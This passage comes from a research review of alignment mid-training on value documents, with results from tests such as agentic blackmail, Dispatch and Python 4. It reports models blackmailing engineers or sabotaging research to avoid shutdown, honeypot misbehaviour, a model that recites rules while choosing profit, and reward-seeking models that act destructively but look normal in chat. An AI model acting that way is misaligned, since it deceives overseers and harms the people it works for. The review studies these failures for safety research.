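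*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeats the test on six open models. The researchers point out that the documents could work in two ways. Documents that praise America might make a model more pro-American whatever comes later. Or they might change what the model learns from the cheese examples, which is the effect that alignment training needs. If $T$ is the strength of a value, that effect is

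$$\bigl[T(\text{documents and cheese}) - T(\text{cheese only})\bigr] - \bigl[T(\text{documents only}) - T(\text{neither})\bigr]$$

Suppose a model favours America in 20% of its answers with neither kind of training, 25% with the cheese examples, 50% with the documents and 70% with both. The documents add 45 percentage points when the cheese examples follow and 30 when they don't, so combining them adds 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

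Of the twelve such measurements, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly above zero, one was borderline, and five could have been zero. The largest were 0.199 for affordability in Mistral Nemo and 0.160 for America in Llama, but neither model showed a clear effect for the other value. In three models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese examples than with them. Each condition had only one training run, and some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, so this is an approximate replication. Still, the results support a direct effect of the documents much better than the claim that the documents determine what models learn from ambiguous examples.

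### Blackmail and sabotage

Developers worry about more serious conduct than the cream cheese example, so Li and colleagues also tested agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer, to protect its goal or avoid being shut down. The alignment fine-tuning used about 10,000 examples with written-out reasoning. The table shows the share of cases in which two Qwen models misbehaved. It includes the rates that Li and colleagues reported and those that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* obtained by retesting the released models.

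| Training | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 54% | 50.9% | 68% | 67.4% |
| Alignment fine-tuning | 14% | 14.0% | 48% | 47.9% |
| Specification documents, then the same fine-tuning | 7% | 10.7% | 5% | 3.3% |

The documents improved Qwen2.5's result from weak to very good. They added only 3 to 7 points for Qwen3, where the fine-tuning examples had already removed most of the problem.

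The retest is good independent support. The researchers also rebuilt the missing training code, trained Qwen2.5 with it, and measured 6% with the documents and 44% without them. One chart in the original paper shows about 50% and 70% for the same two conditions, but the released models and the new runs both agree with the lower figures.

### Reasons and side effects

Specifications seem to work best when they give reasons. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better when the documents explicitly linked a concrete behaviour to the value behind it. In the invoice example, a document that only reports the assistant's admission doesn't explain why the assistant made it.

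Stating a value clearly doesn't tell a developer what else will change when a model learns it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned models on one value at a time. They then tested each model on dilemmas in which other values conflicted. If a model's score for some other value moves from $a$ to $a'$, they define the side effect as

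$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with these side effects. Measures based on the model's internal activations while it applied the values had a correlation of 0.45, about half the highest such a measure could reach. Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning rather than mid-training, so their exact figures may not carry over, but a developer probably still has to train on a specification, rather than just read it, to find out what it does.

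### Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs

Anthropic began its work on constitutional documents after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the model in the test was acting as an agent with tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about fictional AIs in pretraining. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which would be expected if safety training had linked good behaviour mainly to that name.

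One remedy was therefore to train on fiction. A base model wrote stories about a superintelligent AI that behaves as the constitution describes. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories lowered misalignment significantly, although the prompt used to generate them did not mention blackmail or anything else in the tests.

The larger effort combined stories with documents about the constitution, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the researchers added text, up to about 350 million tokens. A separate set of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical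 AI would have worked as well.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on chats. Claude wrote a question for each document to answer, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of the resulting chats. Every kind of document taught facts about the constitution better than the matching chats did, and led to fewer invented claims about it. The difference was slight on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

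The gains also lasted through reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers trained four versions of a small Claude model on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The clearest comparison is between two versions with the same general fine-tuning, only one of which had trained on the constitutional documents. The version trained on the documents started ahead and stayed ahead as both improved. But Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks rewarded cheating.

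All these figures come from a developer testing its own models against its own constitution, and the researchers call for other laboratories to repeat the work. They chose models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have recognised it from that publication. But in the first story experiment, the comparison model received no extra text, so extra text of any kind might explain some of the gain, as it might in OpenAI's test.

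### What fine-tuning can do without documents

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning examples. They used three honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave), which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation. Although this training data closely resembled the test, the rate only fell to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training the model on these responses, which contained reasoning about the assistant's obligations. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as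 much data.

The most effective training data was the least similar to the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security engineer asks whether to let automatic defences shut down more of a power grid without human approval. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

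These percentages are averages over three scenarios, so the 3% is not directly comparable with the 19% blackmail rate after training on documents. The results still show that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps in chats as well as in documents. OpenAI also reports that RL on a small share of tasks about beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond those tasks, with no document training beforehand. Training on documents is one way to make alignment training generalise, and Anthropic got its strongest results by combining several methods.

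### Positive traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a similar attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of good traits. One dataset contained synthetic forum threads, emails and research papers in which Gemini has the traits. Another contained chats in which the assistant shows them, usually while giving difficult advice.

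The team then tested the models in four situations unlike the training data. In the first, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. The second tests whether the model breaks rules to meet a performance target, and the third is a version of the agentic misalignment test. In the fourth, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make the tested model abandon a trait.

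Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four tests. Mid-training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats. General ability stayed about the same in the final models.

The team spent many weeks before mid-training produced a positive result, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, because mid-training a finished assistant could erase its ability to chat or use tools. A model that can no longer use tools can also look safe, because it fails to carry out the harmful action.

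Repeated patterns in the data caused other problems. The team wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is vague. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" In the documents, too many characters began by criticising Gemini and then realised that it had been right. Google DeepMind suspects that a bare list of traits encourages this, because every document has to include a trait, even if it feels forced. The specification that worked best also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to apply them. The team did not test these choices separately, so they are more practical advice than findings.

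In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Cho and colleagues (2026) also reported mixed results from mid-training on a constitution. They found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure or deal with a conflict after supervised fine-tuning.

### Compassion for animals

Most alignment data already promotes honesty and harmlessness, so it is hard to tell what new documents about those values add. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals, which ordinary alignment training largely ignores. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents, many of which claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for animals. For comparison, they trained another copy on about as many questions with compassionate answers.

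The test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, pest control and newly discovered species. Another language model judges the answers on criteria such as whether they consider the animals' interests and suggest less harmful options. Both models answered the questions before and after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples after the animal training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
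|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it was gone after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The first row also exaggerates the benefit of documents as a format, because they contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million. Another experiment compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density, made in the same way. The first scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%, and this difference of 10.9 points is a more believable estimate of what the content contributed.

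The training did not significantly change results on tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to jailbreaks or everyday reasoning. That is reassuring about harm, but it also means that learning compassion did not make the model safer in general. The model did become more compassionate toward people, whom the documents never mentioned, and that gain was still significant after further fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who belong to a group that works on compassion in AI, developed the animal test alongside the training data. They have released both, so others can check the result.

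### Why generic stories about AI did less

These results are more encouraging than those of OpenAI's test, in which documents about well-behaved AIs had little effect on how a reasoning model behaved as an agent. The amount of text can't explain the difference, because OpenAI's set was about as large as Anthropic's main set of over 300 million tokens.

OpenAI's documents were about various fictional AIs, while Anthropic's described the principles of one named character that the finished model would be asked to play. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that linking the values to the role the model will play matters, since documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that only promoted animal welfare.

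Document quality probably mattered too. OpenAI used a dataset that another team had made quickly, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their documents many times. The choice of model that writes the documents can also affect results. With identical templates, documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7% on the animal test, compared with 38.4% for documents by Claude Haiku 4.5, although some of these comparisons relied on a single training run.

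OpenAI also left out safety training, so there were none of the examples that such documents are supposed to help a model interpret. Anthropic trained on its documents first, then on general chats that included a little safety data, and then with RL for harmlessness.

The two developers also used different tests. Anthropic's best-known figures come from blackmail and a few similar scenarios. The alignment documents also helped on OpenAI's version of the blackmail scenario, but OpenAI's disappointing result was an average over a wider range of agentic tasks. The developers may therefore disagree less about the effect of documents than their conclusions suggest. No experiment has changed the documents' content, their quality, the later training and the tests one at a time, so the importance of each is still a matter of judgment.

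### Knowing the values without acting on them

A model that trains on hundreds of millions of tokens about a constitution will learn to describe it, but it may give the right answers about its values without behaving any better. Google DeepMind's first mid-trained models could list the intended traits more accurately but did not reliably show them in conversation. Documents were much better than chats at teaching the model to state the traits, but chats improved its behavior more reliably.

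Kutasov and colleagues looked for the same problem in Claude. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. They take this as evidence that the models had absorbed some of the values. But the models had also trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behavior independently. RL later improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to the open-ended questions.

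The models also gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Fine-tuning on high-quality answers that followed the constitution did not close this gap, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

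## How well do these effects survive later training?

After further training, a model may still know what its mid-training documents said and claim to agree with them, but no longer act on them. For example, an assistant could recite its developer's policy on admitting mistakes, say the policy is good, and then not admit that it overcharged a customer. Tests of knowledge, stated values and behavior can therefore give different results for the same model.

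Some effects last. Tice and colleagues' documents still changed answers to the researchers' own questions after OpenAI's long reinforcement learning (RL), and Anthropic's constitutional documents kept their advantage through RL for harmlessness. But the later training in those experiments did not deliberately contradict the documents. Real post-training data contains mistakes, some of which will reward the wrong motive. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* adds such examples on purpose.

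### A choice between rules and profit

The paper's main test, Dispatch, is set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The model receives a list of crews with their skills, work records and price quotes. It can follow the Charter, a set of rules for sharing out work fairly regardless of price, or choose the cheapest crew, which leaves the most profit. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, has any specialty the voyage requires, and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules settle ties.

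Suppose one qualified crew has made seven voyages this year and asks for 300 coins, and another has made four and asks for 450. A clerk following the Charter would pick the second crew, while a clerk seeking profit would pick the first. If the crews swapped quotes, either clerk would pick the second crew, so the choice would reveal nothing about the clerk's motive.

The researchers trained each base model in three stages. They first mid-trained it on memos, audit reports, newspaper articles and similar documents, mixed with an equal amount of text from Olmo 3's mid-training data. One version of the documents described clerks who follow the Charter, and another described clerks who maximise profit. They mid-trained a control model on the Olmo text alone. They then trained all the models on 100 million tokens of ordinary instructions, so that the models could hold a conversation. Finally, they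 trained them on 8,192 examples of the dispatch task, each answered with a single line naming the crew. In the basic version these examples were ambiguous, because following the Charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same crew.

The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives conflicted. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, chose the crew that the Charter required. Its mid-training included 190 million tokens of documents, about 47.5 million of them distinct.

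| Task examples | Control | Documents about the Charter | Documents about profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 33% | 19% |
| All ambiguous | 37% | 90% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit, the rest ambiguous | 5% | 13% | 0% |
| 2% favour the Charter, the rest ambiguous | 77% | 92% | 38% |
| All favour the Charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the motive the model followed depended largely on the documents. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the clerk picked a cheaper crew over the Charter's choice, the rate at which the Charter-trained model followed the Charter fell from 90% to 13%. Increasing the Charter text to a billion tokens raised this only to 17%. Two Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion weights, showed the same reversal, while a 4-billion-weight Gemma had not responded to the documents in the first place.

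The figure of 2% makes this result look stranger than it is. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they cannot outweigh the 164, and every example that could separate the motives favoured profit. Suppose each of those examples is only 5% more likely under the profit motive than under the Charter. By Bayes' rule, 164 of them multiply the odds in favour of profit by

$$1.05^{164} \approx 3{,}000$$

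which turns odds of 9 to 1 for the Charter into about 330 to 1 against it.

The 164 examples also cut the control model's rate from 37% to 5%, so the Charter documents' advantage over the control shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. More of the profit documents' effect survived. After training in which 2% of examples favoured the Charter, the model trained on the profit documents still chose the Charter's crew 39 points less often than the control did. According to the paper's summary, a little conflicting data erases the effects of mid-training, which is roughly right for the Charter documents but too strong for the profit documents.

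In another run, 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. Most of the benefit of mid-training disappeared again, even though the unambiguous examples were evenly balanced.

### Knowing the rules and choosing the cheaper crew

The researchers next compared two Charter-trained models in conversation, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples and the other also on the 164 profit examples. They quizzed both models on the rules and asked them to explain how they would pick a crew. They also asked about unrelated situations, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the Charter's rules appeared in the answers. Other questions asked the models to choose between following a rule and saving money. In one, a fairness policy gives the next order to a supplier whom the buyer has cancelled on twice, but another supplier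 is cheaper.

The two models scored about equally on knowledge of the rules and stated preference for them, but one followed the Charter in 90% of actual assignments and the other in 13%. A developer who checked only by asking questions would have missed the difference. The paper compares this with Qi and colleagues (2026), who deliberately trained a model to seek reward and found that it took destructive actions but looked normal in chat tests.

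In the main test, the choice that followed the Charter cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. When the researchers varied this gap, the model fine-tuned on ambiguous examples kept following the Charter even as the cost rose. The model whose fine-tuning included the 164 profit examples followed the Charter when doing so was cheap, but much less as the cost rose.

Prompting a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the Charter (mentioned only by name), did not significantly affect its rule-following. Writing out all the rules in the prompt did increase it.

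The same paper repeats the conflict test on blackmail and similar misconduct, using the specification documents of Li and colleagues. When 2% of the fine-tuning answers went against the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. At 20% conflicting answers, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, matching the baseline from ordinary instruction tuning. Qwen3 was less sensitive and reached its baseline only at 80%.

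The rise from 6% to 31% is certainly bad for a developer, and the researchers take it as a sign of fragility. But the benefit of the documents barely shrank at that point, from 38 percentage points to 34. One likely reason is that the other 98% of the fine-tuning answers still supported the specification, whereas in Dispatch they were neutral. Those answers also resembled the blackmail scenarios less than the dispatch examples resembled the dispatch test.

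### Rules that fine-tuning left out

Developers cannot demonstrate a behaviour in every situation, and they hope that documents will cover the situations they leave out. To test this, the researchers used task examples that all favoured the Charter but in which two of its seven rules, the weekly limit and a tie-breaker that favours crews with more deferrals, never affected the answer. Every model, including the control, learned the five demonstrated rules, so the documents weren't needed for those. On the other two, documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-weight Gemma.

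Even this partial success depended on worked cases in the documents. About half of the documents contained them, such as a memo correcting a clerk who had skipped the deferral count and given the voyage to the wrong crew. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate test, they removed the worked cases for all the rules and then fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight Gemma on ambiguous examples. The model followed the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the worked cases and 22% for the control.

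In a second setting, behavior faded even though the fine-tuning examples didn't contradict it. The researchers invented "Python 4", a version of the programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules and left out four others, such as the rule that logical operators must be in capitals. The table shows how often models used the rules on problems designed to call for them, before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples.

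| Model | Demonstrated rules, before | Demonstrated rules, after | Missing rules, before | Missing rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 16% | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Gemma 31B | 39% | 88% | 60% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 91% | 75% | 50% |

The Python 4 solutions in the fine-tuning data did not break the missing rules, but the models still used those rules less. This is probably because the models had a strong tendency from pretraining to write ordinary Python, and the new examples did not reinforce the missing rules.

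Meanwhile, the models solved more problems overall, including problems whose reference solution used a missing rule. They mostly found workarounds, such as multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator. Measuring only whether the programs worked would have wrongly suggested that the rules had survived.

### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

For RL, the researchers needed a model that could already reason. They mid-trained a Gemma base model and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant that Google had built from the same base:

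$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{assistant}} + (W_{\text{mid}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

With supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter documents raised rule-following in this model from 20% to 40%. After RL on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheaper crew. When the models could reason first, the documents gave a moderate advantage before RL and a slightly smaller one after. The comparison is uneven because the Charter model had 190 million tokens of documents, while its control had only a 50-million-token run.

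In its written reasoning, the Charter-trained model often used the rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes repeating phrases that appeared only in its mid-training documents, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

RL did not always have this effect. In a Python 4 test, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model used the missing rules more often as RL went on, though their use levelled off at around 20% while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. The model had barely used either group of rules at the start, so RL could not have reduced their use by much.

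The researchers acknowledge that they tested few model families, mostly with one training run per condition, and that Dispatch is a simple, invented task. They also expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones copied in the study. Another possible limitation is that the task answers gave no reasons, whereas Anthropic got its best results from examples with reasons. Adding short phrases about following the Charter to the answers had no strong effect, but these phrases were much less than explanations.

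### Limiting what later training teaches

Mid-training might also help with bad examples by changing what a model learns from them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about AIs that behave well except in a "quarantine" mode, where they misbehave so that researchers can study their failures. The mode is marked by a newly invented token, whose meaning the model learns only from these documents.

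The researchers mid-trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of old pretraining text. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed the model in quarantine mode throughout. When they tested it without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved 17% of the time on broader tests. For a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents, the rates were 49% and 41%.

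Harmless habits from the same data still carried over outside quarantine mode. For example, when the dangerous advice was in German or Shakespearean English, the model kept using that style. The thousands of harmful examples therefore did less damage than they could have, presumably because the model had learned to associate them with a special situation. In Dispatch, by contrast, nothing distinguished the 164 profit examples from normal work.

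Inoculation prompting takes far fewer resources and did at least as well in most comparisons. The developer adds a system prompt instructing the model to give harmful advice during the harmful fine-tuning, then removes the instruction. This led to less risky advice than the documents did and about the same amount of broader misbehaviour. The documents did better in one RL test that rewarded only dangerous advice. In that test, the most varied set of documents kept misbehaviour low in every run, while prompting failed to do so in at least one. When the reward also covered formatting instructions, prompting did better again.

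Ordinary words could also trigger quarantine-mode behavior without the special token. Telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised risky advice from 21% to 51%, while "sandbox" raised it to 38% and "simulation" to 43%. These cues had no such effect before the harmful fine-tuning.

More documents did not reliably help either. In runs with 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of documents, the rate of risky advice was lowest at 300 million tokens (26%) and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with too many documents the model may learn the misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it. The method hardly worked on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one, though they had tuned the settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model.

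Documents about harmless quirks, such as relating every answer to baking while in quarantine mode, also reduced misbehaviour by about 9 points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests. Some of the benefit therefore comes from simply having a special mode. The method also requires a developer to know which training data is harmful, which is often the hard part. All the tests were single exchanges, so they don't show what would happen over a long task.

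### Reverting to pretraining

Dispatch makes earlier training look weak, but other research suggests that its effects are hard to remove. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue that models are elastic, meaning that an aligned model tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it.

They measure this by compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the size of the encoded text shows how well the model still fits it. Their theory predicts that further training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. In simplified form,

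$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{align}}}{\Delta_{\text{pre}}} \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in fit and $|D|$ the size of the dataset. With 5 trillion tokens of pretraining and 5 billion of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would change a thousand times as much. The exact relation depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers name as the theory's main weakness. Their experiments found that the effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data, but they did not test it across all the stages of training.

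*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that the theory also predicts a rebound, in which models with more alignment training revert faster when something disturbs them. If this holds for mid-training, adding documents late could produce a model that looks better at first but loses the improvement sooner.

One possible remedy is to add the documents earlier. Maini and colleagues' warning tags worked better when added early in training than when added late, and on some dilemmas so did Minder and colleagues' comments. O'Brien and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2026), *Early data exposure improves robustness to subsequent fine-tuning*, among the evidence that changes to a base model affect how its abilities develop later.

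These results are harder to interpret because models that see the curated data earlier often also see more of it. Tice and colleagues, for example, used about ten times as many documents in their early version as in their late one. Their documents also didn't consistently protect models against fine-tuning on harmful advice, so an effect that survives unrelated training may not survive training that works against it.

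### Why small datasets can still win

The 164 profit examples had a stronger effect than the Charter documents, despite containing far less text, because they trained the model on the choice that the test measured, in the same format as the test. The amount of data seems to matter more when later training concerns something else. In Python 4, fine-tuning did not address the missing rules, and the models drifted back towards the ordinary Python of pretraining, much as Ji and colleagues would predict.

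Existing preferences may also explain why the profit documents were harder to overturn than the Charter documents. After ambiguous examples, the GLM control chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time and the Charter's crew 37%, so the profit documents strengthened a preference the model already had, while the Charter documents opposed it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model's results, and the smaller models did not show the same resistance.

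The two lines of research also measure different things. Ji and colleagues measure how well a model fits text. By a similar standard, the effect of the Charter documents survived too, because the model could still recite their rules, though its choice of crew changed. A model can keep nearly everything it learned about a rule and still stop following it, since a few examples are enough to teach it when the rule applies.
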